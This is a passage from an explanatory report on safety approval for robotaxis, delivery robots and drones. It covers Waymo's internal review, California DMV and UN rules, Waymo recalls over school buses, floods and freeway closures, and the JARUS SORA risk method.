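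Three tiers of people take part in the decision. Each method has a specialist owner who recommends targets for it. A steering committee of senior leaders turns these recommendations into formal guidance, and a Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation begins. When the results arrive, the owners report on the new version, the committee recommends a decision and the board makes it. Setting the targets first makes it harder for the board to quietly lower one after a disappointing result.

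The board also decides how the company may use the new version. It chooses which conditions to include, such as denser fog, and how quickly the new software spreads through the fleet. It sets a maximum mileage and divides that mileage between cities. These limits control how much harm an undetected fault could do. If the fleet drives $m_i$ million miles in city *i*, and the injury crash rate there could be as high as $r_i$ per million miles, the expected number of injury crashes could be as high as

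$$\sum_i m_i r_i$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the rate could be as high as 1 injury crash per million miles in a dry city that Waymo knows well and 4 in a rainy city where it has just started. A million miles split equally between the two could lead to up to 2.5 injury crashes. If the board allows only a tenth of the miles in the rainy city, the figure falls to 1.3, and the company still learns something about driving in the rain.

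Favarò and colleagues do not publish the actual targets. They argue that the industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after agreeing on what to measure. They also do not rank the criteria. Some can count for more in practice, since a new criterion at first only informs the decision, but a single poor result rarely decides the outcome. The board forms an overall judgement because nobody has found a way to add up a crash rate, a security weakness and an overdue repair.

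That is a fair reason for not using a single score. However, although Waymo's collision avoidance test doesn't let good results in one group offset bad results in another, the company has published no such rule for the twelve criteria as a whole. If a new version missed its target for pedestrians and met the other eleven criteria, an outsider could not tell from the published procedure whether the board should reject it. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a deployment, so the board evidently does refuse sometimes.

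Waymo has people whose job is to challenge the process, but they all work for the company. The specialists who write its safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and another reviewer checks their work for bias.

### California's two test phases

In California, a company must also satisfy the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on April 28. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, and prepare a safety case that covers its hardware, software and operations.

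The distance required for light vehicles is easy to reach, since twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover it in 25 days. By the rule of three, a clean record over that distance rules out only very dangerous cars. Lorries, which can do more damage because they are heavier, must cover a longer distance. This makes their test more informative, but half a million clean miles is still consistent with a rate of 6 injury crashes per million miles.

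The mileage is more useful as a minimum amount of experience than as proof of safety. Even then, the DMV has to look at where a company drove. As London and Danks would point out, 50,000 miles around a quiet suburb are poor preparation for the centre of San Francisco. Most of the evidence of safety therefore has to come from the safety case, and officials have to decide whether it is convincing.

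The rules also lift California's ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which allows driverless lorries on the state's roads. These lorries still have to stop at weigh stations and follow the other rules for commercial vehicles.

Several of the new requirements apply after approval. Companies must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, far less than the waits during the San Francisco power cut. Local emergency officials can mark out an area that driverless cars may not enter, and a company must direct any cars already there to leave within two minutes. Remote assistants need training, and police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule.

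Manufacturers also have to report the miles they drive, along with system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. If the DMV publishes the mileage, outsiders could finally calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals in California, as the insurers want to do. Reports of hard braking could help identify near misses, though hard braking can be the right response to a child in the road or a mistaken response to a plastic bag.

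When something goes wrong, California's DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or the weather in which it operates. These restrictions are similar to the limits that Waymo's Safety Board sets, except that the company can't lift them. If a fault appears only in fog, the DMV can keep the cars off foggy roads until the manufacturer has fixed it, whereas an authority that could only suspend the whole service might hesitate to act. The DMV is introducing some of the provisions in stages.

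### The UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They have much the same technical content but different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one, a UN Regulation, binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, and that each accepts vehicles the others have approved. The other, a global technical regulation, is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to turn it into national law.

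Countries have six months to object to the binding text, Regulation No. 185, under a legal notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

Both sets of rules cover systems from Level 3 upwards. The draft of the global regulation, as quoted by Sidley, requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving, obey traffic law, and try to make a collision less severe if it can't avoid one. These requirements are broad, and none of them includes a number.

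A manufacturer can't prove that its car will never cause a collision, so in practice it has to convince an assessor that the remaining risk is reasonable. The assessor examines the manufacturer as well as the car. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last car leaves service. This system must have regular internal and external audits.

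The assessor also has to decide how far to trust the tests. Manufacturers have to show that their simulator is credible and explain its limits. If the authority is not satisfied, it can ask for a demonstration or more tests. These could include comparing the simulator with a test track scenario by scenario, which Waymo's published check did not do.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). It then has to use what it learns to update its list of hazards.

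Approval depends heavily on how assessors interpret the standard of a "competent and careful" human driver. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it defines and applies the standard, without favouring any one approach. One company could use a detailed reference driver such as Waymo's NIEON, and another a simpler one with a fixed response time. This flexibility is reasonable while researchers still disagree about reference drivers. But it lets a company choose the comparison that suits its car, so an assessor should ask how the car would compare with other reference drivers.

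The guidance is unfinished. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so Regulation No. 185 could take effect before assessors have an agreed explanation of how to apply it.

Countries that recognise each other's approvals have to trust each other's assessors. In an exchange recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities would apply to countries that receive vehicles as well as those that approve them. The British representative explained that only the approving authority must meet them. This saves dozens of countries from repeating the same expert review, but a weak review in one country can put an unsafe car on the roads of many others. Manufacturers also have some incentive to apply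 wherever they expect the easiest review.

Officials are already discussing amendments. In October the European Commission proposed common provisions for audits, so that one country could rely on another's audits, and measurable criteria for the events that manufacturers must report. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposed emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and a clearer division of duties between the company that builds a car and the company that runs it. Both would have been useful during the San Francisco power cut. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, also describes the rules as the start of a developing framework.

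### A robotaxi without a steering wheel

The United States has no comparable federal approval requirement. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. If the state allows it, a company that adds driving software to an ordinary car can therefore start a robotaxi service without the federal regulator, NHTSA, first assessing how well the car drives.

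Amazon's Zoox received a federal exemption in July 2026. It needed one because its robotaxi has no steering wheel, and many federal standards were written for cars with a human driver who uses ordinary controls.

Zoox would not have needed the exemption if it had put the same software in a car with a steering wheel and pedals, which is odd because the software would have driven no better. A passenger in the back seat could do little with a steering wheel in an emergency. Under the UN rules, both versions would have to pass the same assessment of how they drive.

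NHTSA helped to draft the UN rules and asked the public to comment on them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start incorporating a global regulation into national law after the forum adopts it. A country that can't do so must tell the forum why. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text. One obstacle is that federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective, whereas an assessor must judge whether a safety case is convincing.

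Under this requirement, a manufacturer knows in advance what it has to do, and an official can't reject a car on a whim. The requirement works well for brakes, but it's difficult to extend to driving, for the reason London and Danks give in their argument about context.

For now, states fill some of the gap, and California's rules are much more detailed than the federal government's. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace state rules with a federal framework. A single framework would be simpler for companies that operate in many states. But if Congress overrode California's permits without creating an equivalent federal assessment, a company could be the only judge of whether its cars were ready.

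### Company judgement and independent assessment

There is a reasonable case for letting companies decide. Waymo's engineers know their software better than any official could, see its failures first, and can probably examine a new version much faster than a regulator. The company also has strong reasons to be careful, because it could lose its permits and customers after a bad crash. Its low injury rate over 271 million miles is good evidence that its internal procedure works fairly well.

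But that evidence comes only from Waymo, which has been unusually patient and open. A rival that has promised investors a launch by the end of the year will be tempted to interpret a borderline result generously. It could copy Waymo's twelve criteria and three tiers, choose much weaker targets, and publish a procedure that looked just as rigorous. Waymo also achieved its low crash rate partly under California's permit system, so the rate doesn't show how the company would have behaved without a regulator.

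Independent assessors have no launch date to meet, but they depend on the company for most of their evidence, and few people outside the industry have the expertise to question it. London and Danks acknowledge that a specialised regulator could be captured, meaning it could come to serve the companies it supervises. An assessor who visits once a year may also end up checking whether the paperwork is complete, which is easier than checking whether the car can recognise a funeral procession.

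Dividing the work could address these weaknesses. The company is best placed to run the tests and look for faults, but it shouldn't be the only one to know what counts as a pass. Drug companies generally have to register what a trial will measure before it starts, so that they can't later pick whichever result looks best. A robotaxi company could similarly give the regulator its targets before each evaluation. If the company's board then approved a version that had missed the target for pedestrians, the regulator would know and could ask why. This would add little work for Waymo, which already sets its targets in advance, and the regulator could keep them confidential.

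Companies could still register weak targets in advance, so the regulator would have to set minimum targets for the most serious harms. It could set these more sensibly after seeing what several companies had chosen.

An outside assessor could not review every software release in depth either, so it would be more practical to audit the company's procedure regularly, as the UN rules require, and to examine a few releases without warning. For those releases, the assessor could rerun some of the company's tests and add scenarios that its engineers had never seen. A large gap between the two sets of results would be a reason to limit the fleet's mileage until the company explained it.

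## Which missing capabilities came to light after approval?

After Waymo's robotaxis passed the company's own review and began carrying paying passengers, they made mistakes that nobody had caught beforehand. Most of what outsiders know about these mistakes comes from recall filings, which often explain why a fault happened. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars, so it can usually carry out a recall by changing their software.

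### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars drove past such buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, passed close to students getting off and turned left around the front of the bus. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

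Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This design had caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

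The missing capability was ranking conflicting rules correctly. Staying still for children should always take priority over making room for the bus, but the software did the reverse. Engineers who tested only the new predictions might well have found an improvement, because the fault appeared when those predictions were combined with an older rule. They could have found it by rerunning a set of school bus scenarios on every release, with the bus stopped for between ten seconds and several minutes and other traffic waiting behind. The car would pass only if it stayed still until the stop arm folded away. In the first known case, the car slowed to 5 mph before driving on, so a test that ended once it slowed would have missed the fault.

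Waymo's monitoring detected that first case on September 22, and the company had installed new software in every car by November 17. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

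That is weak evidence that the problem is solved, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and police don't catch every violation. A more informative measure would be how often the cars drive on when they meet a stopped bus, and in December 2025 NHTSA asked how many stopped buses each car had encountered. By the rule of three, 3,000 correct stops in a row would rule out an error rate above one in 1,000. If each of 3,000 cars met one stopped bus a week in term time, Waymo could check a fix to that standard in about a week.

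### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) connects the recall to San Antonio, where floodwater washed a Waymo car off a road.

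Sivak and Schoettle worried in 2015 that a computer might not recognise a flooded road. This car recognised the danger but chose the wrong response. It needed to judge how severe the harm could be and plan a fallback. Slowing down is sensible for a shallow puddle, but a car that can't tell how deep the water is should weigh a needless detour against being swept away. If being swept away is 10,000 times as bad as the detour, the car should turn back whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds one in 10,000.

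An assessor could test this on a track by flooding a lane to various depths and sending the car towards it at various speeds. Waymo found the fault only on faster roads, so a car that stopped correctly at 15 mph might still have driven into the water at 40.

Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding, which did not make them any better at handling floods. The precaution was reasonable, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. In May the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first restrictions may therefore have been too narrow. By October Waymo said it had fixed the problem, Texas Public Radio reports.

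### Closed freeway lanes

About five months after Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways, six of them drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and into planned roadworks, one on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19. On May 18, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo describes these 13 incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for its June recall.

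Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo car that month when it entered a construction zone. Slade told CBS News that there were signs and lights, with police in the distance, "and it sped up" (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

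Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. If a lorry merges too close, for example, the empty space beyond the cones may look like the safest place to go. The cars therefore lacked the ability to interpret a road that no longer matches the map and to judge which of two dangers is worse.

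On a test track, an assessor could set up closures that aren't on the car's map, with wide gaps between the cones or a patrol car in place of a sign. Some tests should add a second hazard that gives the car a reason to enter the closed lane. Others should start with the car already inside the closure, to check whether it detects the closure and slows down, which Slade's car apparently did not do.

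All 13 incidents happened on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so an assessor should count how many different closures the cars have handled, not how many cars got past each one.

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and updated their software in June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and let remote assistants help more. Cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

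Even after the improvements, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the cars had failed to recognise lanes being closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo restricted where its cars could operate on November 6, but three days later three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones. These 11 incidents led to recall 26E086, which covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars.

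### California's freeway ban

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited one incident in which three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another in which a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

The officers were carrying out a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris further on. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down. People ahead might have believed the road was empty.

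Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before meeting one, but stayed behind the police because an officer swerving with lights on clearly wants drivers to stay back. A car needs the same ability to infer what people want from their actions. An assessor could stage traffic breaks with different numbers of patrol cars, including patterns the developers have never seen, and fail any car that tries to pass.

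Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets but continued to serve ordinary streets. To return to California's freeways, it must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has set no timetable. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix, and by early December there was no sign that the DMV had lifted the ban.

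The conditions don't include a published threshold, but the rule of three gives a rough idea of what one might require. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. With the same amount of freeway driving per day, 11 days without an incident would be enough to show that the rate had fallen, and about 110 would be enough to show that it had fallen to a tenth. Both periods would need to be longer in practice because the incidents come in clusters.

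Waymo can test on freeways with safety drivers, but a few test cars would take far longer than the whole fleet to encounter as many closures. Staging closures on a track could speed up the testing. The DMV would also have to count each time a safety driver took over near a closure, since a careful safety driver would prevent the incidents the test is meant to measure.

### An officer hidden by traffic

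On May 8, 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off without a signal from the officer and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. Waymo linked only this crash to the fault, which led to recall 26E087.

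The car interpreted the gesture correctly but failed to remember the instruction. It could therefore have got full marks in a test of whether it understands officers' signals. Research such as *BeyondSight* tests whether a model keeps track of hidden road users, but a car also has to remember their instructions. An assessor could use a lorry to block the car's view of the officer, for two seconds in some tests and thirty in others, and check that the car stays still.

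The car also has to detect when an instruction no longer applies. If it waited indefinitely for an officer who had gone home, it would block the junction. It could contact a remote assistant, but at a big event many cars might do so at once. The crash may also have exposed a second weakness, since a careful driver edges forward slowly when an obstruction blocks the view.

Hogan also warns that officers might divert a robotaxi onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. Since November this could happen to any Waymo car in California. Developers have to decide in advance whether the car should obey the officer or stay within its operating domain, and what it should do if neither is safe.

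### Blocked crews and the Cruise crash

A car can cause serious trouble without hitting anyone. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises a Fast Company investigation of hundreds of pages of records from public bodies in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. During the power cut of December 2025, firefighters on their way to the burning substation lost several minutes moving a stuck Waymo car out of their way. Staff had to remove about 60 cars from the roads by hand. Austin police described cars that entered areas officers had closed or failed to recognise funeral processions, a situation London and Danks had warned about.

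The cars' fallback was to stop and ask for help, but it didn't take account of who needed the road. Cummings estimates that each resulting blockage takes about 20 minutes to resolve, a long time for someone waiting for an ambulance. An assessor could stop a car in a narrow street, send a fire engine towards it and time how long the car takes to get out of the way. The test should include a case where the connection to the remote assistants fails.

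A poor fallback can also injure someone directly. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle hit her. The robotaxi had misjudged the collision and tried to pull over with her underneath it. Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole* recounts that California suspended Cruise's permit and the company stopped all its robotaxi operations.

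Pulling over is normally a good response to a crash, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, but the car first has to locate everyone involved. An ordinary pedestrian test ends when the car stops or hits the dummy. To find this fault, an assessor would have to continue the test after the impact, with the dummy partly out of the sensors' view, and fail the car if it moved.

Waymo's earlier recalls involved less serious misjudgements. In 2024, an empty car hit a telephone pole at 8 mph because its software underestimated the damage this would cause. In December 2023, two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed. The truck faced a different way from the vehicle towing it, and both cars' software predicted its movements wrongly, much as several cars later drove into the same freeway closures.

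### Why a safe fleet can lack basic skills

Rivers lists stopping when a police officer says so among the things people do fairly reliably. On this view, Waymo's low crash rate hid gaps that even a learner driver wouldn't have. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that Waymo described the November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety. The company also points out that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

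The comparison with a learner is a little unfair, because human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often they do before deciding on that recall. But a person usually breaks the rule through impatience or inattention, while a software fault can make thousands of cars break it whenever the same circumstances arise.

A fleet can have such faults and still have a low crash rate because the situations are rare. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, as Waymo's did on city streets. That makes about 13 injury crashes a month. Suppose also, using invented figures, that its cars enter closed lanes ten times a month and one entry in 50 injures someone. That would add 0.2 injury crashes a month, an increase of about 1.5%, which nobody would notice. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so it couldn't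 have revealed this problem in any case.

The lack of injuries is only mildly reassuring. If each entry into a closed lane has a probability *p* of injuring someone, the highest *p* that 11 harmless entries leave plausible is given by

$$(1-p)^{11} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.24$$

So the risk could be as high as about one in four per entry, even if the entries were independent. The true risk is probably much lower, because cars in the wrong lane still try to avoid people and vehicles. But a single crash at freeway speed could kill several workers. Similar caution applies to Tesla's claim, reported by Texas Public Radio, that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since mid-2025.

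Whether monitoring worked as intended depends on whether it only has to find faults or also has to lead to fixes that last.

| Fault | First event in the filing or reports | Fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | In every car by November 17, 2025 | Most reported incidents came after the fix |
| Closed freeway lanes | April 11, 2026 | In every car by June 29, 2026 | 11 more incidents in October and November |
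| Flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | Restrictions the same day; fixed by October, according to Waymo | Service paused in two states in May |
| Officer out of sight | May 8, 2026 | Complete on November 6, 2026 | Too early to tell |

Waymo found several of these faults quickly and restricted its cars within a day of the flood and of the Bay Area incidents. Outsiders also helped find faults. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation after a media report, and school districts kept their own records. The fixes were less successful. After the officer crash, cars with the same fault stayed on the road for up to six months, although Waymo knows of no other crash caused by the fault.

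A fix should therefore have to pass its own check, with a test of the situation that went wrong and a count of how often the cars handle it correctly afterwards. California now requires something close to this for freeways, and Waymo's cars can't return to them until the company shows that its corrections work. After the school bus recall, the cars kept encountering school buses, and NHTSA opened its inquiry into the fix almost a year after Waymo installed it.

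## What must delivery robots and drones show?

A Waymo car is heavy and fast enough to kill a road worker if it misreads a closed freeway lane. A delivery robot that makes a similar mistake at walking pace will usually just bump into something. Regulators therefore ask much less of delivery robots. They mostly limit the robots' speed, size and where they can go, and do little to test how well they interpret a street.

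### How limits can replace proof of ability

The energy that a moving machine brings to a crash is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A 35 kg robot at 6 km/h carries about 49 joules. A 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h carries about 193,000, nearly 4,000 times as much. Because the speed is squared, halving a robot's speed reduces the energy more than halving its weight does.

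A low speed also reduces how far ahead the robot has to predict. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it stops within about 1.5 metres. The car needs about 19 metres, even if it responds as quickly and brakes four times as hard. The car therefore has to predict what a child will do before she reaches the road, while the robot can often wait until she is nearly in front of it. Restricting where the robot operates also helps, since on a traffic-free campus it never has to judge a gap between cars. The same reasoning supports requiring more testing for vehicles with a harder task, as California does by setting a longer test mileage for heavy lorries.

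However, the 49 joules are only the robot's own energy. If it trips a 70 kg adult whose body drops by a metre, the fall releases about 690 joules, 14 times as much. A speed limit therefore does little to protect an old man with a walking stick unless the robot can also detect the stick.

### Harm from a robot that has stopped

A delivery robot can trap someone even when it isn't moving. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* describes an older case in which a campus withdrew its robots after a student in a wheelchair said that one had trapped her on a kerb ramp. The robots apparently waited on the ramp for a gap in the traffic. This seemingly cautious behaviour can leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports that several robots blocked a pavement in Chicago in September 2026.

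A low speed limit can make some situations more dangerous. At 6 km/h, a robot takes about seven seconds to cross 12 metres of railway track, and if a wheel jams beside a rail, the robot becomes an obstacle for a train. At a fire, a robot that stops across a hose or a doorway delays the crew, even if it was moving slowly.

An assessor could test for these problems fairly cheaply. In one test, a wheelchair user would approach a kerb ramp from each side, and the assessor would fail any robot that hadn't cleared the ramp by the time she arrived. At a mock rail crossing, the robot should start crossing only if the far side is clear. The assessor could then disable a wheel halfway across and time how long the company takes to notice and warn the railway. At a mock fire, the robot should leave when a firefighter waves it away, even if it has lost its connection to remote staff.

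### Rules and standards for pavement robots

Pennsylvania, San Francisco and Japan have set very different limits.

Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots weighing up to 550 pounds, not counting cargo, to travel at 12 mph on pavements and 25 mph on roads. At the weight limit and 12 mph, a robot has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, more than 70 times as much as the 35 kg robot. Limits this loose can replace much less of the proof that a robot is safe. The law requires robots to give way to pedestrians but doesn't set a detection test to show that they can.

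San Francisco's 2017 permit rules were far stricter. They limited robots to 3 mph, made them yield to pedestrians and required a human operator within 30 feet. The operator could step in whenever a robot failed to detect someone, so the city didn't need to know how often robots would fail. For the same reason, a clean record under those rules was little evidence of how a robot would behave alone.

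Japan changed its traffic law in 2023 to allow remotely monitored robots. They can travel at up to 6 km/h, can be no larger than about 120 by 70 by 120 cm, and must follow pedestrian rules and keep out of pedestrians' way. A company has to notify the local public safety commission before it starts. An industry association reviews robots against its own safety standard, but it represents the companies that make and run them.

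A robot can give way only to people it detects. A rule could require it to detect a small child, a white cane and a wheelchair at 3 metres, twice its stopping distance, in rain and at dusk. By the rule of three, 300 varied trials without a miss would rule out a miss rate above 1% with about 95% confidence.

Cities also need to know about problems less serious than a crash, such as blocked ramps, which the person affected may never report. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are exploring ways to get data from the companies, as well as revenue that could pay for more accessible pavements.

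Two product standards cover other parts of the problem. ISO 13482, first published in 2014 for personal care robots, requires the maker to identify hazards, remove what it can by design, guard against the rest and warn users about what remains. UL 3300, for consumer and service robots, covers hazards such as fire, electric shock and injury from moving parts. Both are useful because a battery fire can hurt someone however well the robot makes decisions. But a robot could pass an assessment of all these hazards and still block a kerb ramp while it waits.

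### Two smashed bus shelters

Two delivery robots broke the glass of Chicago bus shelters in March 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. A robot run by Serve Robotics rolled into a side panel, and two days later one run by Coco Robotics hit another shelter. Coco's robots have a top speed of about 5 mph, so a low speed limit doesn't prevent all damage.

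Serve paid for the repair and Coco opened an internal investigation. Alderman Daniel La Spata said the robots would not expand in his ward, where most residents who answered a survey opposed them. Alderman Walter Burnett said he would judge the companies on how well they followed safety protocols during the city's trial, which runs until May 2027. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* reports that a petition against the robots had gathered more than 3,700 signatures. Neither alderman named a number for judging the trial, so Chicago could finish it without agreeing on what counts as success.

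These crashes would probably not surprise Missy Cummings, who has long warned that computer vision is brittle, meaning it can fail when conditions differ slightly from those its developers had in mind. She moved from studying drones to studying self-driving cars because, as she told The Deep View, "the technologies are all the same". On this view, delivery machines share the weaknesses of driverless cars, and they often have cheaper sensors. An employee of the pavement-robot maker Starship said that its target price of $2,250 per robot meant "every sensor is quite crappy" (MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers* (2018)).

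Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compares delivery robots to self-driving cars that meet situations their developers haven't modelled. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) gives the example of clean glass, which is harder to see than a dirty surface. Two companies' robots hit the same kind of object in one week, which may be a coincidence but is what one would expect if both had trouble with glass.

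Coco said this was its first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries. Serve said its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident. These figures are good evidence that such crashes are rare. One crash in a million miles is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.7 per million miles, but even that would be low for a machine that rarely hurts anyone.

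The records are much less useful for judging everyday nuisance. "A structure like this" excludes collisions with people, bicycles and parked cars, and Serve decides what counts as serious. Neither figure includes blocked ramps. A city could ask the company how many times a robot forced someone to stop or leave the pavement, per thousand people it passed, and check the answer against a sample of the company's video.

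### The JARUS assessment for drones

A drone that falls from 100 metres hits the ground fast, so flying slowly doesn't protect people the way low speed does with a delivery robot. Aviation authorities instead assess how likely the drone is to go out of control, and who would be underneath or nearby if it did. The standard method comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, and the EU's aviation safety agency has built it into European guidance (EASA, 2025).

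JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) starts from limits on harm to people not involved in the flight. A drone should kill fewer than one person on the ground per million flight hours. It should collide with a crewed aircraft less than once in 10 million hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and less than once in a billion hours where air traffic controllers separate aircraft. JARUS chose these figures to match what society already accepts from crewed aviation.

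Suppose a delivery drone flies out of its pilot's sight over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. The drone is about the size of Wing's Hummingbird, which is just over a metre wide, and its top speed is 35 metres per second.

The assessor looks up the drone's ground risk class, on a scale from 1 to 10, using its size, its top speed and the most densely populated area under its route. This drone gets class 6. The operator can lower the class with safeguards, which must usually reduce the risk tenfold for each point. Most people in the suburb are indoors, and the drone is too light to break through a roof, which takes off one point. A parachute shown to soften the impact takes off another, leaving class 4.

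Air risk has four classes, from *a*, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to *d*, where they are common. Suppose the airspace starts in class *c*. If the operator keeps the drone away from a hospital's helicopter routes and shows that encounters are rarer than usual, the authority may accept class *b*. The drone must then have some way to detect other aircraft, and might avoid them by descending quickly.

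A table combines the ground and air risk classes into an assurance level from I to VI, which represents how confident the authority must be that the flight stays under control. For example, ground class 4 and air class *b* give level III.

**Containment.** The drone might also fly away, so the assessor considers the area it could reach in three minutes at top speed, here a distance of 6.3 km. At level III, basic containment measures are enough if that area averages under 50,000 people per square kilometre and no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within 1 km of the flight zone.

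**Evidence.** The operator then must address 17 safety objectives, such as crew training, maintenance and the radio link. At level III, nine objectives need medium-strength evidence. Another six need low-strength evidence, and for these the operator's own declaration is mostly enough. Operating procedures need the strongest evidence. The operator doesn't have to show that essential parts meet an airworthiness design standard.

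One way to support the technical claims is to fly the drone for many hours without losing control of it. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) permits a loss-of-control rate of $10^{-\text{level}}$ per flight hour, which the rule of three converts into test hours. The table shows how much the safeguards matter in the example.

| Safeguards on the ground | Ground class | Level | Permitted loss of control | Test hours without one |
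|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| People indoors | 5 | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| People indoors, plus parachute | 4 | III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |

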